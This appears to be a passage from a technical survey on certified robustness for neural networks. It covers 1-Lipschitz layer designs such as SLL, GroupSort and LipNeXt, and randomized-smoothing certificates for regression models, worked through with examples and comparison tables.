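The Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse for every layer at every training step. For a convolution, it operates on the Fourier blocks, so the network still needs Fourier transforms after training, as Brau and colleagues point out. The exponential of a convolution is an infinite series of repeated convolutions, so the designer has to cut it off. Singla and Feizi, who developed this layer, keep 5 terms during training and 12 afterwards, according to Prach and Lampert's *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*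 (2023). If A has norm 1, the terms after the twelfth add up to less than one part in 100 million.

The AOL layer (for "almost orthogonal Lipschitz") avoids inverses and series. It starts from any matrix P and divides column i by

√(Σⱼ |(PᵀP)ᵢⱼ|),

where the entries of PᵀP measure how much pairs of columns overlap. If the columns are already perpendicular, this rescales each to length 1. Otherwise it shrinks overlapping columns further, just enough to guarantee a norm of at most 1. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the divisors are √2 and √3, and the resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. It therefore shortens some changes considerably, although Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that such layers end up nearly orthogonal after training.

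### Layers that use the slope limits of ReLU

A layer can also be 1-Lipschitz because of how its matrices and its activation function work together. The SLL layer returns

x − 2PT⁻¹ ReLU(Pᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix large enough that vᵀPᵀPv ≤ vᵀTv for every v. Suppose the input changes by d, the inputs to the ReLUs by p = Pᵀd, and their outputs by q. Multiplying out the squared length of the output change gives

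‖d − 2PT⁻¹q‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4 Σ qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)/Tᵢ.

LipSDP relies on the inequality qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0, which holds for ReLU. The same inequality implies that this layer's output never changes by more than its input. For a single input with P = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester published in 2023, comes directly from the LipSDP condition. Kuang and colleagues write it as

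√2 AᵀΨ ReLU(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and a Cayley transform produces A and B. Take Ψ = I, b = 0, B with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2, and A with both entries 1/√2. The weights are then (1, −1) before the ReLUs and (1, 1) after them, which is the network that computes |x|. Its layer norms multiply to 2, but the construction guarantees a constant of 1. Training can therefore use networks that the product bound would rule out.

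A third option is to impose the LipSDP condition on an ordinary network during training. This is difficult because the condition contains products of weights and multipliers, so it is not convex when both can vary. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) changes variables to make the condition convex, then alternates between taking gradient steps on the weights and solving a semidefinite program. The computation needed to solve this program grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

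For larger networks, they split the condition into one condition per layer. Their theorem shows that the best value for each layer is the square of its spectral norm, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives the ordinary product bound and loses LipSDP's advantage. They also check these conditions only on random low-dimensional subspaces, which does not prove that they hold in every direction, so the certifier should compute a full bound for the final weights.

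### What ReLU loses and sorting restores

Limiting every weight matrix to norm 1 makes plain ReLU networks much less expressive. For example, they cannot compute |x|. Its slope is −1 below zero and 1 above, so no layer can shrink a change in the input. But a ReLU that is off removes its part of the change. If any ReLU that affects the output switches off somewhere, the absolute value of the slope there falls below 1, and if none does, the network is linear.

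Scaling both layers of the |x| network down to norm 1 changes its output to |x|/2. Multiplying the output by 2 restores |x| but doubles the bound, which halves the certified radius.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) concluded that every layer must preserve the length of the gradient during backpropagation. They proposed GroupSort, which preserves this length because it only reorders values within groups. Sorting a pair of numbers is equivalent to taking an absolute value between two rotations. Hu and colleagues rotate (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), take the absolute value of the first entry and rotate back, which gives the larger number followed by the smaller.

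A residual connection also solves the problem, as the equation −|x| = x − 2 ReLU(x) suggests. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed, bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for functions with several outputs, such as one that predicts a camera's position. The designer could train a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each of the three coordinates, but the combined network can have a Lipschitz constant of √3.

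### How large a GroupSort network must be

Tanielian and colleagues limit the weights differently. In the first layer, each neuron's weight vector has length at most 1. In later layers, the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most 1. A neuron's output then never changes by more than the largest change in the layer before it, so every neuron is a 1-Lipschitz function of the network's input.

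GroupSort can compute maxima and minima, and any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of minima of the pieces' formulas. Tanielian and colleagues use this to show that their GroupSort networks can exactly represent every such function that is 1-Lipschitz. For a function with m pieces on convex regions, 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 layers and 3m² + m − 1 neurons are enough. For 32 pieces, that is 11 layers and 3,103 neurons.

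Their main theorem is that these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on the unit cube with d ≥ 2 inputs to within an error η, using a depth on the order of d² log₂(2√d/η). For η = 0.1, the size formula given earlier, (2√d/η)^(d²), comes to 640,000 for two inputs and about 10²⁶⁵ for twelve. Larger sorting groups reduce the exponent only from d² to d² − 1.

The published proof has a gap because it replaces the function with straight-line interpolation between sample points and treats the result as 1-Lipschitz, even though interpolation can increase the slope. For example, the distance from the origin is 1-Lipschitz, and it equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Interpolating over that triangle gives x₁ + x₂, whose slope is √2.

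Another construction leads to the same conclusion. The McShane–Whitney formula, minᵢ (yᵢ + ‖x − xᵢ‖), is 1-Lipschitz, and it remains 1-Lipschitz when each distance is replaced with a maximum of finitely many planes of slope 1. The resulting formula contains only planes, maxima and minima, so a GroupSort network can compute it. For small η, this construction also needs fewer neurons than the theorem's formula.

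### A function that MaxMin networks cannot represent

Most 1-Lipschitz networks for Euclidean certificates limit spectral norms instead, and the theorem fails for them. Prach and Lampert give a counterexample with one input. Their function equals x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½, so its slope is 1, then −1, then 1 again.

Suppose a network built from absolute values represents this function, and consider the first unit that folds its input, at a point x₀. The inputs x₀ + δ/2 and x₀ − δ/2 give this unit the same output. If the unit carried a fraction θ of the change, the two signals are at most √(1 − θ²)·δ apart after it, and later layers cannot increase that distance. But for large δ, the function's values at these two inputs differ by δ − 2, which eventually exceeds that limit. MaxMin networks cannot represent this function either, for the same reason, because MaxMin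 is an absolute value between rotations.

Under the weight limits of Tanielian and colleagues, a network can easily represent the same function by computing max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1). The network needs three copies of x, one with its sign reversed. Making these copies doesn't increase the Lipschitz bound if a layer's change is measured by its largest entry, but a matrix that makes three copies has spectral norm √3.

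Prach and Lampert also trained small networks on this function between −3 and 3. The MaxMin network visibly failed to fit it, while a network whose activation function has the same zigzag shape fitted it much better. They prove that networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one input with finitely many pieces. In image classification, the activation raised certified accuracy in seven of nine settings, but by less than one percentage point each time. It may help more in regression, where the target function determines the slope everywhere.

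### Regression error at a fixed constant

If L is below the steepest slope of the target f, no network with Lipschitz constant L can fit f exactly. The smallest possible maximum error is half the largest amount by which |f(x) − f(y)| exceeds L|x − y|. The table gives this limit, and the certified radius for a tolerance of 0.1, for f(x) = sin(15x), which has a steepest slope of 15 between 0 and 1.

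| Enforced L | Smallest possible maximum error | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.0067 |

Tanielian and colleagues tested the case in the last row. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on sin(15x)/15, which is the same problem with the labels divided by 15. The networks had up to eight layers of 20 neurons and were trained on 100 points. On clean data, ReLU networks without weight limits had a slightly lower maximum error than GroupSort networks, but their Lipschitz constants exceeded 1. When the labels had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ReLU networks without weight limits fitted the noise. Their constant rose to nearly 2.7, and their predictions were worse than GroupSort's. ReLU networks with limited weights did worse than GroupSort on both clean and noisy data, and their constants were far below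 1.

They also fitted a function with 32 linear pieces. The error shrank as the network grew from 2 to 20 layers, and the deepest network, with about 1,000 neurons, fitted the function almost exactly. These experiments used Björck orthonormalization, which limits spectral norms, so they do not test the class of networks in the theorem.

Kuang and colleagues tested regression on real images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders limited to Lipschitz constant 1 in a learned norm. The table gives the mean squared training error, in thousandths, for three sizes of the compressed code. Principal component analysis (PCA), the linear baseline, also has constant 1.

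| Method | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| MaxMin | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.27 |
| SLL | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| AOL | 38.85 | 20.18 | 5.11 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| Quadrature | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

The MaxMin and SLL networks came within half a percent of PCA, so they apparently learned little more than a linear projection. Even when a theorem shows that a network can represent a function, training may not find that function.

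Kuang and colleagues' quadrature network replaces each value x with the pair cos x and sin x. Because sin² x + cos² x = 1, this preserves the length of small changes. Training adds the product bound to the loss and raises that term's weight whenever the bound exceeds the target. The lower error is encouraging, but the experiment covers one simple dataset. The constant may also exceed 1 in ordinary Euclidean distance, because the learned norm weights pixel changes differently.

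The same paper varies the enforced constant L for digit classifiers. As L rose from 10 to 100, the quadrature network's training loss fell from 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and every L. The loss fell so far because cross-entropy keeps decreasing as score differences grow, even when the labels are already right. These results therefore provide little evidence about how regression error depends on L.

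Some regression tasks need a limited Lipschitz constant for reasons other than resistance to altered inputs. Brau and colleagues describe work by Massi and colleagues, who simulate audio circuits using networks in place of the nonlinear components. The simulation repeats a calculation until it settles, which is certain to happen only if each round brings any two states closer together, and a network with a limited constant can guarantee this. Kuang and colleagues note that a learned model of a dynamical system stays stable when its output becomes its next input, provided its constant is at most 1.

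### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues attribute the small size of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks largely to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal. LipNeXt keeps its weights orthogonal throughout training, with no separate θ and no transform inside the network. Each update multiplies the current matrix by exp(A), where A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so in exact arithmetic the weights stay on the orthogonal manifold, the set of all orthogonal matrices.

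Large models train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms of the exponential series are enough. If the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + A + A²/2. This matrix stretches some directions by at most about two parts in ten million, which could add up to 0.1% over 5,000 steps. LipNeXt therefore uses a singular value decomposition at the end of each pass through the data to set all singular values back to 1.

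LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. Suppose a convolution has two weights, a and b, in a row. A single bright pixel of value 1 becomes a and b, so preserving length requires a² + b² = 1. Two adjacent bright pixels become a, a + b and b, whose squares add up to 2 + 2ab. This must equal 2, the sum of the squares of the original pixels, so one of the weights must be zero. More generally, Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on one channel, with wrap-around edges and a kernel that is small compared with the image, preserves all lengths only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign.

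A LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix and shifts a sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions. It then mixes the channels again and takes the absolute value of three quarters of them. Learned position values, added at the start of the block, help the network tell locations apart. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two certified radii, 36/255 and 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate covering the stated radius. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy.

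| Model | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by eight points over LiResNet. At the smaller radius, it beat BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet was trained without generated images, but by only half a point when BRONet used them, although LipNeXt had 23 times as many parameters. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have long exceeded 80% accuracy on unaltered images, so limiting the constant still lowers accuracy substantially.

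Hu and colleagues write that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, but their tables list several larger ones, including an SLL network with 1.1 billion. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, that network certified 23.2% of images at radius 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%. LipNeXt's advance is that it continues to improve with size. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped up to 64 layers, but 128 layers did no better.

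The billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Part of this speed comes from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds by up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. If rounding let each of 32 layers amplify changes in its input by 0.4%, the network's constant would be 1.14 and the stated radii would be about 14% too large. The certifier can correct for this by computing an upper bound on the norm of every stored matrix.

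### What would have to carry over to regression

LipNeXt shows that Lipschitz certification can scale to a network with two billion parameters. The network's Lipschitz constant is known from its design, and certifying an image takes one ordinary prediction. But LipNeXt is a classifier that Hu and colleagues trained from scratch, and its design cannot be used to certify a large model already trained without such limits.

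A regression network could use LipNeXt's orthogonal updates and shifts unchanged, because they do not depend on the task, but the last layers might need to change. LipNeXt reduces each channel to the Euclidean length of its values across the image, which discards their positions unless earlier layers have encoded them. A network that locates a camera may need those positions. It could instead apply a final matrix of norm 1 to all the values and multiply the result by L.

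The training loss would also have to change, because LipNeXt's loss enlarges the margins between class scores, and regression has no class scores. A regression network would instead minimize its prediction error with L fixed by the tolerance and the desired radius, so any failure to fit the target would appear directly as error in metres.

L = 10 may be possible for the camera network. Two positions 100 m apart would need images at least 10 apart in Euclidean distance. For 480 by 854 pixels, that is a root-mean-square difference of only 2.3 grey levels per channel value, which views from opposite ends of a scene should easily exceed. Similar-looking places could still be hard to tell apart under this limit, and the radius of 0.05 would cover only weak changes to an image. Experiments are needed to determine how accurately a billion-parameter network could locate the camera with L = 10, since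 LipNeXt's results on ImageNet do not show this.

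## Certifying large regression models by adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing can be used with an existing large regression model, even one that can only be queried, whereas a design like LipNeXt cannot. It runs the existing model, called the base model, on many noisy copies of the input and combines the answers into one prediction. The guarantee covers this combined prediction, not the base model itself.

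If the prediction is the average of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input, it has a Lipschitz bound that depends only on the noise level and the range of the outputs, not on the number of weights. This bound is usually too loose for regression, so most methods also use the model's observed outputs around each input.

### Why averaging over noise limits the slope

Let f be a base model with one output between −M and M, and let e be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input entry. The smoothed model is the average g(x) = E[f(x + e)]. Moving x moves the centre of the noise distribution, so one can find the slope of g by differentiating the Gaussian density instead of f. In the direction of a unit vector u, the slope is

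u·∇g(x) = E[f(x + e) (u·e)] / σ².

The output f never exceeds M in size, and the average size of u·e is σ√(2/π). The slope of g is therefore at most

(M/σ) √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 M/σ.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives this proof for M = σ = 1, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) extends it to other noise levels. The proof doesn't use a derivative of f, so f can have jumps. Even the runway system of Theau and Ducoffe would have a Lipschitz constant after averaging if its outputs stayed within a fixed range. No smaller bound holds for every f, because a step from −M to M has this maximum slope after averaging.

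Suppose the camera network returns a coordinate between −50 and 50 m, and the noise has σ = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The Lipschitz constant is then at most 399 m per unit of input. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, the certified radius is 0.00125, which is about a third of a grey level in one channel. Reducing the bound to 10 m per unit would require noise with σ = 4, four times the full range of a pixel.

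A sharper version of the bound depends on where the prediction lies in the output range. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the fact that σΦ⁻¹((g + M)/2M) has Lipschitz constant 1. For a prediction 1 m from the end of the range, this raises the radius from 0.00125 to 0.0156, but in the middle of the range the radius barely increases. Chiang and colleagues consider this dependence on position a weakness, since an attacker can target predictions near the middle.

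These bounds apply to the exact average, but the user has only a sample average. If the outputs can range over 100 m, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3.8 million samples to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the sample average is within 0.1 m of the exact one. If the outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.5 m, 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.005 m, but the user has to rely on an estimate of that standard deviation.

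### Taking the median

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with the median, which a few extreme outputs hardly affect. If the input changes by at most r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the outputs at the original input:

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ).

For r = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If both lie within ε of the original median, the prediction is certified. The proof applies the sharper Lipschitz property to the probability that an output falls below a given threshold. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, so the outputs need not be bounded. The median can still jump, because the median of a step function is again a step function. Median smoothing therefore gives a certificate at each input but no Lipschitz constant.

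Chiang and colleagues applied the method to object detectors, which return the corner coordinates of a box around each object. They left the detector YOLOv3 unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. With 2,000 noisy copies of each image, average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 48.7% to about 32% on unaltered images. The score guaranteed for all changes to an image up to length 0.36 was about 4%. Without the denoiser, the score on unaltered images was 9.5% and the guaranteed score was 0.4%.

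The guarantee was probably far from tight, because the share of objects found fell by only 1.1% under an actual attack within the same radius. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) later adapted averages and medians to predicting where pedestrians will walk, and *FS-IQA* (2025) describes a denoised median for models that score image quality.

### A guarantee that allows exceptions

In *RS-Reg*, Rekavandi and colleagues let the user choose a probability P and accept any output within ε of f(x), the base model's prediction for the unaltered input. A randomized model is robust at radius r if, for every input change of size up to r, each output coordinate is acceptable with probability at least P. A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that the output always stays within its bound.

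Suppose a single noisy copy of the original input gives an acceptable output with probability at least p_A. The certified radius for a single noisy run of the base model is then

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.95 and P = 0.8, the radius is 0.08. If p_A is below P, the formula gives a negative number and there is no certificate. The guarantee covers the base model only when noise is added to the input, so it does not cover the model's answer to an altered image without noise.

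Averaging several runs should help, but a single extreme output can pull the average out of the accepted range. Rekavandi and colleagues therefore assume bounded outputs and, for a finite number of samples, widen the accepted range. Their 200% "discount" widens a tolerance of 5 m to 15 m. In their simulation, averaging without the discount improved the radius only slightly. They published this work in a journal in 2025, but had already published a better way to combine the outputs in 2024.

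### Trimmed averages and camera localization

Rekavandi and colleagues sort the n outputs, discard a fraction α at each end and average the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches ½ it becomes the median. If no more than αn outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes them all, so the average is acceptable. For example, suppose each of 50 outputs is acceptable with probability 0.9. All 50 are acceptable only 0.5% of the time, but after discarding ten at each end, the average is acceptable at least 99% of the time.

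Let q be the probability with which each output must be acceptable for the trimmed average to be acceptable with probability P. The radius becomes

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With ten outputs, four discarded at each end and P = 0.8, q is about 0.67. In the example above, this raises the radius from 0.08 to 0.12.

Rekavandi and colleagues tested the method on DSAC*, a system that locates a camera from an image. They used 1,633 images from three outdoor scenes, with σ between 0.05 and 0.1. The tests ran on one ordinary processor with 16 GB of memory, far less than LipSDP would need for images of this size. Trimming lowered the "certified median error" at every attack size they plotted. This measure adds 1.5 m to an image's error when the attack exceeds the image's certified radius. An uncertified prediction can be wrong by much more than 1.5 m, so the measure is not an upper bound on the error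 under attack. The method could not certify some images, often ones that were badly lit or had a blocked view.

The guarantees had other weaknesses. In two of the scenes P was 0.8, so a certified coordinate could be unacceptable in one run out of five. The definition treats coordinates separately, so the guaranteed probability that all three are acceptable at once is only 40%. Rekavandi and colleagues estimated p_A from 100 noisy copies with 75% confidence. Even if all 100 outputs were acceptable, the radius in the scene with σ = 0.05 could not exceed about 0.09. That covers a change of 22 grey levels in one channel value, or a fiftieth of a level in every value.

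### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank use how much the outputs vary, not just how many are acceptable. Let C be an upper bound on the variance of f(x + e), and let w be the ratio between the noise density after an input change δ and the density before it. The smoothed prediction then changes by

g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[(f(x + e) − g(x)) (w − 1)].

The variance of w is exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most √C · √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1). Setting this equal to ε gives the certified radius

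R = σ √log(1 + ε²/C).

If noise with σ = 0.1 gives the camera coordinate a standard deviation of 5 m, the certified radius for a tolerance of 0.5 m is 0.010, which is eight times the radius obtained from the output range alone. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the radius is 0.083. The outputs must have finite variance, but they do not have to be bounded.

The variance does not indicate how much of the variation comes from a steady slope, so Zhang and Frank also estimate G, the length of the gradient of g. They can do this from the same noisy outputs, without access to the model's weights. The largest possible change at distance R is then

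R G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

For small R, the last factor is roughly proportional to R², so the gradient determines most of the change. In the example with a standard deviation of 5 m, a gradient of 10 m per unit raises the radius from 0.010 to 0.026.

Zhang and Frank tested two versions that also use the known output range on two tasks. The first task was to predict the rotation of handwritten digits to within 10°, using a network with about 50,000 parameters. The second was to estimate people's ages to within 6 years from 64 by 64 colour images, using a pretrained model they left unchanged. The table gives the mean certified radius over 100 images, at the best noise level for each method.

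| Information used | Digit rotation | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Share of acceptable outputs (trimmed average) | 0.120 | 0.82 |
| Variance and output range | 0.090 | 1.65 |
| Variance, gradient and output range | 0.210 | 2.15 |

A radius of 0.210 covers a change of nearly two grey levels in every pixel of a digit. With the gradient, 95 of the 100 digits were predicted to within 10° and certified at a radius of 0.15, compared with 39 with the trimmed average. For age prediction, the best noise level was σ = 0.75, or about 191 grey levels. Zhang and Frank found that the smoothed model's error increased with the noise. A model that returned the same age for everyone would have an unlimited radius, so a larger radius is useful only if the predictions remain accurate.

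The confidence limits for the variance and gradient rely on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the number of samples grows. In a test on digits with σ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, a search found harmful changes inside the certified radius on two of 100 images, which Zhang and Frank consider consistent with the stated confidence. On the 82 images where the search found a limit to the model's stability, that limit averaged 3.4 times the certified radius.

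It is also unclear how well the gradient estimate works for large images. Zhang and Frank note that the error in the estimate's direction scales with the number of input values divided by the number of samples. This ratio was about 0.08 for the digits and 2.5 for the faces. For the 480 by 854 camera images with 10,000 samples, it would be 123.

### Which prediction the guarantee protects

Zhang and Frank criticize *RS-Reg* and trimmed averaging because both judge outputs by their distance from f(x), the base model's prediction without noise, although the deployed system returns the smoothed prediction. Suppose the base model returns 10 m for an image, but nearly all noisy copies give 12 m. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, neither method gives a certificate, even though the smoothed prediction may hardly move when the image changes. They say the original proofs no longer hold if the distance is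 measured from the smoothed prediction instead.

With a certificate centred on f(x), the smoothed model's predictions before and after the change are each within ε of f(x) with probability P. When both are, they differ by at most 2ε. For P = 0.8, the probability that both are within ε is guaranteed to be at least 60%.

The different centres also make the radii in the table hard to compare. At σ = 0.5 and above, trimmed averaging certified none of the digits, perhaps partly because noise had moved the typical prediction away from f(x). The comparison also used 0.9 for both methods, but for trimmed averaging this is the probability that a prediction is acceptable, while for Zhang and Frank's method it is the confidence in the estimated variance and gradient.

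*TrajRS* (2026) centres its certificate on the true answer instead. Its smoothed function indicates only whether a predicted pedestrian path is within a safe distance of the true path in at least half the noisy runs. Because the certificate requires the true path, it is useful for testing but not in deployment.

### Smoothing compared with a Lipschitz certificate

The table compares these guarantees with a Lipschitz certificate for the original network.

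| Certificate | Protected prediction | Centre | Outputs need limits | Type of guarantee | Model runs per image in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound of the network | original model | its own prediction | no | certain, apart from rounding | 1, once the bound is known |
| Median | smoothed model | its own prediction | no | 99.999% confidence for each limit | 2,000 |
| Trimmed average | smoothed model | base prediction | no | acceptable with probability P, estimated with stated confidence | about 110 |
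| Average, using variance and gradient | smoothed model | its own prediction | optional | approximate confidence, 90 or 95% | 5,000 to 10,000 |

Brau and colleagues say the two main drawbacks of smoothing are that it requires a lot of computation and that its guarantees are only probabilistic. Zhang and Frank's certificates for digits took 5 to 10 seconds each on an A100 processor. At 10,000 samples per image, certifying every image from a camera that takes 30 a second would require 300,000 model runs a second. A larger base model requires more computation per run, but the formulas stay the same.

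Noise can also reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) averaged 20 noisy runs of models that predict vehicles' paths. At a roundabout, noise of 0.25 m in the observed positions raised the average error of the model Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 0.34 m without an attack. Under an attack limited to 0.25 m, smoothing cut the error from 4.99 to 1.41 m. When they trained the model with noise in the vehicle's control inputs and used the same noise for prediction, the errors were 0.38 m without an attack and 0.49 m with one. Another model, ADAPT, became slightly more accurate with noise in the control inputs, even without an attack or retraining. These results come from particular attacks and do not guarantee the same accuracy under others.

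In high dimensions, Gaussian smoothing works poorly for norms that allow small changes in every input entry. Rekavandi and colleagues show that a radius in the max norm is the Euclidean radius divided by √d, where d is the number of inputs. For the camera images, √d is about 1,109. In the example with an output standard deviation of 0.5 m, covering a change of one grey level in every channel value would require noise with σ of about 5.2, more than five times the full pixel range, even if the added noise did not make the outputs vary more. A certifier with access to the weights can avoid this loss by bounding the max-norm Lipschitz constant directly.

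The two approaches can also be combined. Delattre and colleagues assume that the base classifier has a limited Lipschitz constant and use this to enlarge the radii from smoothing. They support the assumption with estimated local constants, which do not prove it. For a regression model with a proven constant L and outputs between −M and M, the steepest case is a straight ramp from −M to M, so the average has a constant of at most

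L (2Φ(M/(Lσ)) − 1).

With M = 50 m, σ = 0.1 and L = 500 m per unit, this gives a bound of 341 m per unit, compared with 399 from smoothing alone. With L = 10, it gives 10, so smoothing does not improve the global bound of a network whose Lipschitz constant is that small.
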